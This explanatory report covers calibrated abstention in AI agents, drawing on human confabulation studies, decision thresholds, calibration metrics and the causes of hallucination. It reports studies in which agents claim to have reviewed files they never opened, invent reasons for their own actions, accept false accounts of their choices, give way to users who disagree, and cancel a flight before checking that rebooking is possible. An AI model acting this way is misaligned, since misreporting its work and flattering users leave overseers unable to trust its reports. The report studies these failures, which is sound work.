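# When an AI agent should say "I don't know": calibrated abstention and knowledge of its own actions

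## What does it mean for an agent to say "I don't know"?

Calibrated abstention is an AI system's ability to decline to answer, explain itself or act when its grounds for doing so are too weak, and to go ahead when they are strong enough. Interest in it grew because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems. It adds that AI agents pose greater risks because they act on their own, which gives people less chance to step in before harm occurs. An agent can also be wrong about what it did an hour ago and why it did it.

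### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, using a procedure that adjusts the strengths of its internal connections to improve its predictions. It then answers using patterns learned in training rather than handwritten answers or rules. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

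A model can only produce text. The central point of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, is that the model "never runs anything on its own". A developer supplies a list of tools, such as search, file access and code execution, along with the user's request. To see a file, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and the file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the whole updated conversation and either requests another tool or writes its final answer. A model that pursues a task over many steps in this way is an agent.

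Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The transcript may end with the agent telling a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. When someone asks an agent about its earlier actions, the transcript is its main evidence.

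### Ten files and three questions

Suppose a manager asks an agent to review ten project files. The agent opens seven and writes a confident summary. The manager then asks what the files say, which ones the agent read, and why it skipped three.

This situation is common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks of this kind. Each task was small enough for a model to take in all the text at once, but in most runs the model left at least one file unopened.

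The question of what the files say is about the world. The agent has the text of seven files but may have only the filenames of the other three, so the honest reply about those is "I don't know what they say." The agent can find out by opening them.

If an agent is asked which files it read, the answer is in the transcript, which lists its requests and their results. Saying "I don't know" here would usually be over-abstention, which means declining to answer when the system could have answered correctly. One exception is an agent that picks up a job in a fresh session with only notes from the previous one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that it then depends on those notes for its account of what happened. The word "read" is also vague. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if a single line unique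 to it reached the model, so an agent could touch all ten files and still have read very little of them.

If the agent replies that it reviewed all ten, it overclaims, meaning that it reports work its own transcript shows it did not do. Smyth and colleagues sort reports of incomplete reviews by what they disclose. In an admission, the agent says that some files went unread. In an omission, it does not mention the gap, and in an explicit overclaim, it claims full coverage. Explicit overclaims occurred in about half of the incomplete reviews. The classification depends on how the report compares with the transcript, not on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone or whether its summary happened to be right.

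The manager's hardest question is why the agent skipped three files. Sometimes the transcript shows the reason, such as a permission error on the request for file eight. Often, though, it contains only seven requests and a summary, with nothing about the remaining files. The agent may never have decided to skip them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers showed a model ten options and told it to choose one secretly. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript, and therefore the same model state, so no particular choice existed in any of them. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the model's context, the model could report it, giving that option about 99.9% of its answer probability.

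Something in the computation made the agent stop after seven files, but that cause need not be a reason the agent held and can now look up. If the agent tells the manager that the other three files were duplicates, when duplication had nothing to do with why it stopped, it has given a spurious explanation, which is a plausible account of its own behaviour that does not match the cause. "I don't know why" may be the only accurate reply, and opening the missing files will not tell the agent why it stopped.

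One report can mix these kinds of ignorance, as in a case from Yang and colleagues. A user complained of missing tables in a database. The agent added code meant to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded any chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and every chunk did. The agent had made the edit, but it was wrong about the edit's effect, which is a fact about the world, and it had not checked. A report can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not the job succeeded. Here the agent could accurately have said, "I added the calls, and I don't know yet whether they fix the error."

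### Confidence and calibration

Most real cases fall between knowing and not knowing. A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

Suppose the agent makes 100 statements about the files, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it is well calibrated, about 54 of the first group and 24 of the second will be true. If only 40 of the first group (67%) are true, the agent is overconfident.

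Calibration alone is not enough for a manager to know which statements to check. The well-calibrated agent gets 78 of 100 statements right, but an agent that gave all 100 a confidence of 78% would be calibrated too. Calibration alone also doesn't determine when an agent should abstain. If the first agent withholds every statement below 80% confidence, it avoids 16 errors but also withholds 24 true statements. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which sets the threshold, the confidence below which abstaining is better than answering.

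Readers cannot infer these numbers from an agent's tone. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was too weak a signal to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Errors, guesses, confabulations and lies

A model's falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

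The word covers more than one kind of error, however. Suppose the agent in the running example falsely reports, "File nine says the project is on schedule." If it opened file nine and misread a table, it had grounds for the sentence and made an honest error. If it never opened file nine and extrapolated from the others, it guessed. A guess can turn out true, and it misleads nobody if the agent labels it as a guess, but it becomes a problem when it looks like a finding. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who bluffs on a written exam by giving a specific answer with little confidence in it.

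Confabulation is a term from psychology and philosophy. Coltheart and Turner, quoted in Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), define it as answering a question without access to the answer, "rather than saying 'I don't know'", and with no intention to deceive. Bortolotti argues that the fault is the lack of grounds for the answer, so a confabulated story could be true by luck. Most are false, and this report uses the word to mean a false account given without intent to deceive.

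Bortolotti's examples distinguish confabulation from honest error. Shoppers choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Sylvia says she took the rightmost pair because she believed it was the brightest. Her belief is false, but she explains her choice correctly. Roberto takes the same pair because of its position but is unaware of this, so he confabulates when he also cites its brightness. A third shopper, Swati, hears "why did you choose it?" as a request for a justification and gives a generally good reason for preferring a pair of stockings, without trying to describe how she chose. The manager's question about the skipped files is ambiguous in the same way, so an agent that replies with sensible reasons for skipping files may not be describing its own run.

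Some machine-learning researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one. This definition suits factual questions, where a tester can ask again and compare the answers. It would miss an agent's invented reason for skipping three files if the agent gave the same reason every time.

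The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A false statement that the speaker believes is therefore not a lie. Silence is not a lie either, because the speaker makes no statement, so an agent that does not mention the three unread files may mislead the manager without lying.

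Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, extend the definition to models. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently across related questions when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it. Honesty is therefore distinct from accuracy, since a model that sincerely states a false belief is honest but inaccurate. The definition also assumes that the concepts of belief and intent can usefully be applied to models, which philosophers dispute.

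The transcript can prove that the agent never opened file nine, but not what the model represented internally when it wrote the sentence. An overclaim may be an error, a confabulation or a lie, and people can apply a definition that leaves out intent without knowing which it was.

### What abstention looks like

An agent abstains when it declines to give an answer, give an explanation or take an action because its grounds for doing so are too weak. Saying "I don't know" is the plainest way to abstain. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), describes a spectrum from full refusal to partial abstention, in which the agent gives part of an answer and withholds the rest. For the manager, the most useful response is probably a partial answer that summarizes seven files and clearly states that it leaves three out.

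A clarifying question is appropriate when the request is missing information. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a payroll agent told to "give Sarah a bonus", without being told which Sarah, how much, or what for. An agent that fills in these details makes those decisions for the user. Models routinely do this with ordinary questions. When the prompts in *Wrong with Confidence* left out what the question referred to, only 27 of 471 attempted answers first stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

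Sometimes an agent doesn't know because it is missing evidence. If it reports "The request for file eight failed," the manager learns that the file's contents are still unknown. An agent that carries on as though the file were empty is treating a failed request as evidence about what the file contains.

The last form is stopping before an action. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat existed. They reported this accurately, but too late to help the user. *AgentAbstain* therefore counts only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification, with the critical action withheld. Halting silently does not count, nor does acting while expressing doubt. Wen and colleagues, who write about chatbots, do accept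 an expression of uncertainty as abstention. Each definition suits its setting, because a reader can take doubt into account when using an answer, but expressing doubt does not restore a deleted file.

An agent cannot always tell in advance that it should stop. Liu and colleagues define eight triggers for stopping, five of which are visible before work begins: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes and insufficient tools. The other three, tool failure, conflicting evidence and emerging risk, appear only during the work. Stopping need not end the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that blocks the next tool call and requires the agent to identify what is missing. The agent then asks a question, makes a single limited check or hands off to a person.

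Refusing a harmful request is not abstention in the sense used here, although Wen and colleagues classify it that way. A model that declines to write malware may know exactly how to write it, and better evidence about the world would not change its reply. Abstention ends once someone supplies the missing information. The distinction affects how models are scored. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Smyth and colleagues tested, refused to carry out three reviews with a security or risk framing. They sensibly left those tasks out of its score, since a refusal to look at the files does not show whether the model would have admitted to not reading them.

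Missing permission is a borderline case between abstention and refusal. A payroll agent may know which Sarah to pay, how much and why, but still lack approval for the payment. This is closer to abstention, because the agent can go ahead once the right person approves.

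## Why would an agent that must answer invent an explanation?

When the manager asks the agent why it skipped three files, the question presupposes that it had a reason. Suppose the agent can only reply with a reason, perhaps because the report form requires one or because its instructions tell it always to explain itself. The best it can do then is give the most plausible of the candidate reasons, which can be more plausible than the others and still be improbable.

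### The best reply can be probably false

Suppose the transcript leaves four possible explanations for why the agent skipped the three files: it took them for duplicates (probability 0.35), judged that seven files were enough (0.30), thought the filenames looked irrelevant (0.20), or lost track of the list (0.15). An agent that must answer gives the most likely one, "I skipped them because they were duplicates," even though it has a 65% chance of being false.

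An agent that gives an explanation only when the probability that it is true is above 0.5 would say that it doesn't know. Over 100 questions like this one, it would withhold 35 true explanations and avoid 65 false ones. This is better than answering if a false explanation does at least as much harm as a true one does good.

Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, which makes false explanations slightly more common. If the agent gave each reason in proportion to its probability, its chance of giving the true one would be 0.35² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.275, so 72.5% of its explanations would be false.

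Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the true cause is on the list. The agent may never have had a reason for stopping. If there is a 40% chance that none of the four candidates is right, each probability shrinks by 40% and the top one falls to 0.21. The order of the candidates doesn't change, so the agent gives the manager the same reply as before, but that reply is now false 79% of the time.

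So far the agent has ranked its candidate explanations by probability. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, doubts that models do this. He borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true, and argues that training favours the lovely ones because it rewards text that people find compelling. Adding detail can make an explanation more compelling without making it more likely. "They were duplicates and the deadline was close" sounds better informed than "they were duplicates", but it cannot be more probable. If the deadline mattered in half of the cases where duplication did, the longer explanation has a probability of 0.175.

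Chacón Sartori also tested models on two computing tasks, compiler optimization and the tuning of machine-learning settings. On the task where the models could observe less of what determined the outcome, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. On the other task, where the causes were easier to observe, the gap was 30 points in the opposite direction, because the models diagnosed the problem but failed to fix it. The pattern may not hold beyond these two tasks, but it is a reason not to treat an agent's success as evidence that it has correctly explained how it succeeded.

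### People who could have said "I don't know"

The argument so far concerns an agent that can't say "I don't know", but people nearly always can. If lacking that option were the only cause of invented explanations, people asked about their own behaviour would admit ignorance whenever they didn't know the answer.

Bortolotti's stocking shoppers are based on a real experiment. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, ran what looked like a consumer survey, asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

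In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later, when they had to name a detergent, that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the rate of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

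Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by judging how plausible a cause would be, using theories learned from their culture or experience, rather than by remembering the mental process. The agent does something close to this when it must pick from a list of reasons. The best evidence for Nisbett and Wilson's proposal comes from a study by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then estimated how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated how such details would influence them.

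The two groups gave similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. Both were accurate about what affected ratings of the applicant's intelligence. The readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' 0.98. For ratings of how much the readers liked her and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' estimates were poor (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders' were no better or worse. The readers were right about intelligence because everyone knows what ought to affect a judgment of it.

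Nisbett and Wilson therefore suggest a stricter standard for self-knowledge, under which a person's report should be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. The same standard works for agents. If any reader of the transcript could have written the agent's explanation, it may well be true, but it isn't evidence that the agent has special knowledge of itself.

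People do admit ignorance about some of their mental processes. When asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name, they usually say "I don't know, it just came to me," yet they answer fluently when asked why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to feel certain when the candidate causes are few, easy to bring to mind, plausible, and familiar from similar cases, but a candidate can meet all of those conditions without having caused anything.

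These experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have looked silly, and a preference across 52 people cannot show that any particular shopper chose by position. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have named a real cause, with the word pair only adding to it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings experiment misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about.

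Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this last problem. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The figure was at most 26% even after counting every sign of suspicion from later interviews. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

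After the swap, the question "why did you choose her?" rested on a false premise, but most people gave a reason anyway. Johansson and colleagues had expected replies such as "I don't know" to be more common after a swap, but they were not. Independent raters also found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how confident, detailed or emotional they were. Some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others cited features that only the original face had, so they retained some trace of their real choice. Many replies were too general to assign to either face. Because explanations of real choices looked so much like explanations of choices nobody had made, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary explanations are often confabulated too. They call this a radical reading, and their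 data do not establish it.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out politeness, the possibility that people found it awkward to tell the experimenter something had gone wrong. In the same interviews, 84% of the people who had noticed nothing believed that they would have noticed such a swap. They didn't know how fragile their knowledge of their own choices was, so they had no reason to hold back from explaining them.

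The clearest cases come from a small group of patients whose surgeons treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In most people only the left half can speak, and after the operation it no longer receives what the right half sees. Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of the experiments, describes them in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). In one, the right half of a patient's brain saw a snowstorm and the left half saw a chicken's foot. The patient then picked matching pictures, a shovel with the left hand (which the right half controls) and a chicken with the right. Gazzaniga asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left half had to answer without knowing about the snow. The patient replied at once, beginning with "Oh, that's simple" (according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning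 strategies*), and said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

In a similar test, the researchers sent the written command "stand up" to the right hemisphere alone. The patient stood and, when asked why, said, "Oh, I needed to stretch," as LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) recall in *A little history goes a long way*. LeDoux had worked on the original experiments, and the researchers thought at the time that people are uncomfortable seeing themselves do something they did not intend, and relieve the discomfort by finding a reason.

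Split-brain patients could admit ignorance. When a picture reached only the right hemisphere and someone asked what they had seen, they said they had seen nothing. They invented explanations when they had to account for something their own hand had visibly done. Perhaps "nothing" was a natural answer to the question about the picture, while the question about the hand seemed to require a cause, and a plausible one was in view. There were few such patients, and Gazzaniga warns that the right hemispheres of the first three could handle an unusual amount of language. But in these experiments, unlike those with stockings and faces, the researchers knew both what had caused the action and that the speaker had no access to that cause.

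### Four conditions for an honest "I don't know"

These people were free to say that they didn't know, and mostly they gave reasons. Permission is therefore not enough. An agent can be expected to avoid spurious explanations, and still be useful, only if it meets four conditions:

- The option exists: "I don't know" is a reply it may give.
- Using the option pays: abstaining from a weak answer earns more than guessing.
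- The agent has a signal that it is unsure.
- It can reach the relevant facts about itself.

The arithmetic of the skipped files shows why the option matters. Without it, the agent says "duplicates" however low the probability falls.

Rewards matter because people and agents won't use an option that leaves them worse off. None of the experiments rewarded people for admitting ignorance, and in conversation a person who can't explain their own choice looks a little foolish. Suppose an agent gets one point for a true reason and nothing for a false reason or "I don't know". A reason with a 35% chance of being true then earns 0.35 points on average, so the agent scores better by giving it than by abstaining, even if it knows exactly how weak the reason is.

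The people in the face experiment seem to have lacked this signal. Suppose the agent may abstain, and gains by doing so when its chance of being right is below 0.5. If it puts its confidence in "duplicates" at 0.8 when the true probability is 0.35, it will answer anyway and produce the same 65 false explanations per 100 as the agent that had no choice. The signal also has to concern the agent's actual reason for acting. An agent can be justifiably confident that duplication is a good reason to skip a file, yet have no grounds for thinking that it was the reason in this run.

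An agent that is allowed to say "I don't know", gains from saying it when unsure, and can tell when it is unsure will be honest without any access to its own workings. But it will have to say "I don't know" every time the manager asks why it did something. If it can find the facts, such as a permission error on file eight in its transcript, it can give a well-supported answer instead. When the transcript doesn't show the reason, experiments on introspection are needed to find out whether anything inside the model can supply it. Split-brain patients show that it is possible to lack a fact without noticing. The speaking hemisphere had no access to the cause of the left hand's choice, but the patient answered as though nothing were missing.

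### Models asked about their own choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied choice blindness research to AI, starting with the people who help train it. Developers often pay annotators to compare pairs of model answers, then train models to produce the kind people prefer. Wu gave 50 annotators 20 such pairs each. For four of the pairs, the page after the choice showed the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the annotator to justify choosing it. Annotators reported 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps.

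One annotator picked an answer explaining how Lucifer came to share a name with the morning star, the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the annotator praised it for being specific and accurate.

That annotator's reply was not typical. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped-in text. Another 34.5% drew on the answer that the annotator had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results. Wu's annotators also had less freedom than Johansson's participants, because they had to write a justification and the software checked its length and variety. A bare "I don't know" would probably have been rejected, though annotators could have written that the page displayed the wrong answer, as a few did. The 91% therefore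 measures how often people failed to object, and is much too high as an estimate of how often they invented a reason.

Wu then ran a version of the test on fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, using 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer and gave its reasoning. In the next message, Wu congratulated it as if it had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Models have an advantage over people here because they can reread their first reply in the conversation. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. A model that accepted it could contradict itself completely. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, then called the same answer focused and clear after the false claim.

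To find out what the successful models were relying on, Wu repeated the test with the reasoning removed from the model's first reply, leaving only the letter of its choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models became significantly worse, one improved, and six stayed near perfect.

| First reply in the conversation | DeepSeek-R1 accepts the false claim |
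|---|---|
| Choice with reasoning | 1.5% |
| Choice only | 51.7% |

Wu concludes that some models were matching the question against the wording of their earlier reasoning and were not monitoring themselves. DeepSeek-R1 went along with the user about half the time even though the letter it needed was still there, so access to a record does not guarantee that a model will use it. The other six models stayed near perfect, so not all language models have this weakness. Their success does not demonstrate introspection, since they could pass by reading one letter.

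What the user seems to want also matters. In a separate condition, the user correctly stated which answer the model had preferred, but said the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The thirteen models with clean data gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Changing a choice is different from misreporting it, and some of these judgments were close calls. But several models that had reliably corrected a false account of their choice abandoned that choice as soon as the user disagreed. A model that gives way so easily may also supply a reason when the user plainly expects one.

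Wu's models had to explain a choice they had not made, whereas Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models, five of them newer than Wu's, to explain their own judgments. The models read three short exam answers about happiness and matched them to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led it to its original matches.

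DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model. It mentioned stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. It was also the worst at the task. When the prompt didn't include where the texts came from, it got 23% of the matches right, compared with the third expected from guessing, and its average confidence was 88%, the highest of the six. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its errors does not indicate how well it judges, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

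The explanations may still have been correct. DeepSeek V4 gave the teenager's formal answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 trials, which is what a stereotype about age and formality would produce. But anyone who had seen the texts, the wrong matches and the true ages could have offered the same diagnosis. Nisbett and Wilson's standard would require comparing each model's explanation with an outsider's, which Lee did not do. The evidence is also limited to three short texts and a count of words that cannot distinguish self-criticism from other uses of "stereotype". It does show that a fluent admission of error, made after someone has supplied the right answer, is weak evidence of whether the model could have recognized its uncertainty beforehand.

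Lee's instructions required a match for every text, so the models had no official way to abstain. Only GPT-5.6 Sol declined anyway, in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that age or gender cannot reliably be inferred from an anonymous piece of writing. Twelve of those sessions used a prompt that attributed the texts to a community-college biology final. The texts were the same in every condition, so the description of their source seems to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. Some of these replies may have been closer to refusals to profile students than to admissions of ignorance.

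## When is "I don't know" better than a guess, and why do models guess anyway?

An agent with a doubtful answer has to weigh its chance of being right against the harm of being wrong. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the agent's confidence p is accurate, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that fraction is the threshold t.

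With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. An agent with a confidence of 0.6 would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 0.8 it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The reply "I skipped them because they were duplicates" has a 35% chance of being true, so it would lose 1.6 points on average. The threshold falls to 0.5 with a penalty of 1 and rises to 0.9 with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making.

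In practice, L is hard to choose because some wrong answers do more harm than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The harm also depends on how the answer is used. A false "they were duplicates" may not matter much if the manager only wants to know roughly how the review went, but it matters a great deal if the manager then deletes the three files.

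Saying "I don't know" can lose points too, for example by delaying the manager. If it loses *a* points, the threshold for answering falls to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*), which is 0.5 when *L* = 3 and *a* = 1. The agent may also be able to check. If checking settles the question at a penalty of *k* points, the agent earns 1 − *k*. At a confidence of 0.8, that beats answering whenever *k* is below 0.8, and the penalty for opening three unread files is usually far smaller.

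### Chow's reject option

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the design with the lowest expected loss. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

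In the modern notation of *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The machine should reject when its most probable reading has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the threshold rule in different units. In the points used above, a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a right one, and abstaining scores 1 point less. Dividing both differences by 1 + L gives a penalty of 1 for an error and c = 1/(1 + L) for a rejection, so the threshold 1 − c equals L/(1 + L). For L = 3, the penalty for a rejection is a quarter of the penalty for an error.

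Chow's rule needs the true probabilities. According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), it is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data. Language models' confidence scores are always estimates, so it matters how good they are and in what respect.

### Good calibration, poor separation

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. A tester groups answers by confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. The overconfident agent described earlier was right on only 40 of the 60 statements it made with 90% confidence, a gap of about 23 points. If its other 40 statements have no gap, its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 23, or about 14 points.

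A model can have a low calibration error and still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues give two extreme examples. A model that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero, while a model that is always right but also reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

A risk-coverage curve is more informative for decisions about abstaining. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The curve shows how risk changes as lowering the threshold raises coverage.

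The two calibrated agents from the same example, each right about 78 of 100 statements, have very different curves. With L = 3, the agent that divides its statements between 90% and 60% confidence makes only the 60 statements at 90%, because the rest fall below the threshold. It makes 6 errors, a risk of 10%, and scores 54 − 18 = 36 points. The agent with 78% confidence in everything makes all 100 statements, with a risk of 22%, and scores 78 − 66 = 12. It can't lower its risk by reducing its coverage because it can't tell which of its statements are more likely to be wrong.

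Researchers call the missing ability "discrimination". A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results and found that most values for realistic factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85.

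They then simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. The data were artificial, shaped to resemble a published calibration chart, so the percentages are not measurements of any deployed model. But the simulation shows that a strict threshold can make even a well-calibrated model withhold many of its right answers.

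### Why error-free training text still leads to errors

In *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation of why models don't follow the threshold rule. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. The first half of their explanation concerns pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

False statements in that text are an obvious source of errors, so Kalai and colleagues assume there are none. They then compare producing true statements with the easier-looking task of recognizing them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as the training text was, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to label each one. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are E plausible falsehoods,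 the tester labels a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V valid statements, and m as the share of labels that are wrong, the result is

rate of false output ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

If the model mislabels 10% of the test set, the share of its generated output that is false will be at least about 20%, minus two corrections that are often small.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test set. Each falsehood accounts for 1/(2E) of the set, but the tester labels it valid only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. The tester can also label a true statement false because the model gives it a low probability. Together, such statements make up at most V/E of the model's output. If they are a larger share of the training text, and the model generates low-probability text about as often as the training text contains it,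 falsehoods must account for the difference.

The last condition concerns δ, the difference between how often the model's output and the training text land above the 1/E cut-off. Pretraining tends to make δ small, since a model with a large δ could improve its predictions simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A small δ is a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, not any confidence the model reports. A model can avoid errors if its δ is large, as when it responds to everything with "I don't know" and so never states a falsehood. The bound therefore explains errors in models fresh from pretraining, but does not prove that a finished product must hallucinate.

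Well-known causes of misclassification also cause false output. One is using the wrong kind of model. Older language models predicted each word from only the previous two. If a sentence began with "she" or "he" and later reached "was completely out of", they could not use the pronoun to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two pronouns were equally common, such a model would be wrong at least half the time. A second cause is that some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. For example, nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, whereas spelling has patterns and models rarely get it wrong.

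For patternless facts, the error rate depends on the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen only once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the data. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. Those birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were chosen at random after training, so nothing the model learned can help it guess them.

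The full bound is the one-off rate minus 2/364 (for the 364 wrong dates), a term for chance variation, and δ. With 100 million training examples, the chance term is about 1.5 percentage points, so if the one-off rate is 20% and δ is zero, the model gives false output at least 18% of the time. The paper also describes a simple calibrated procedure that memorizes the facts it has seen and guesses the rest. Its error rate is close to this limit.

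*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports controlled simulations of this relationship, in which hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and, in some cases, halved their hallucinations, which is consistent with calibration causing some of the errors.

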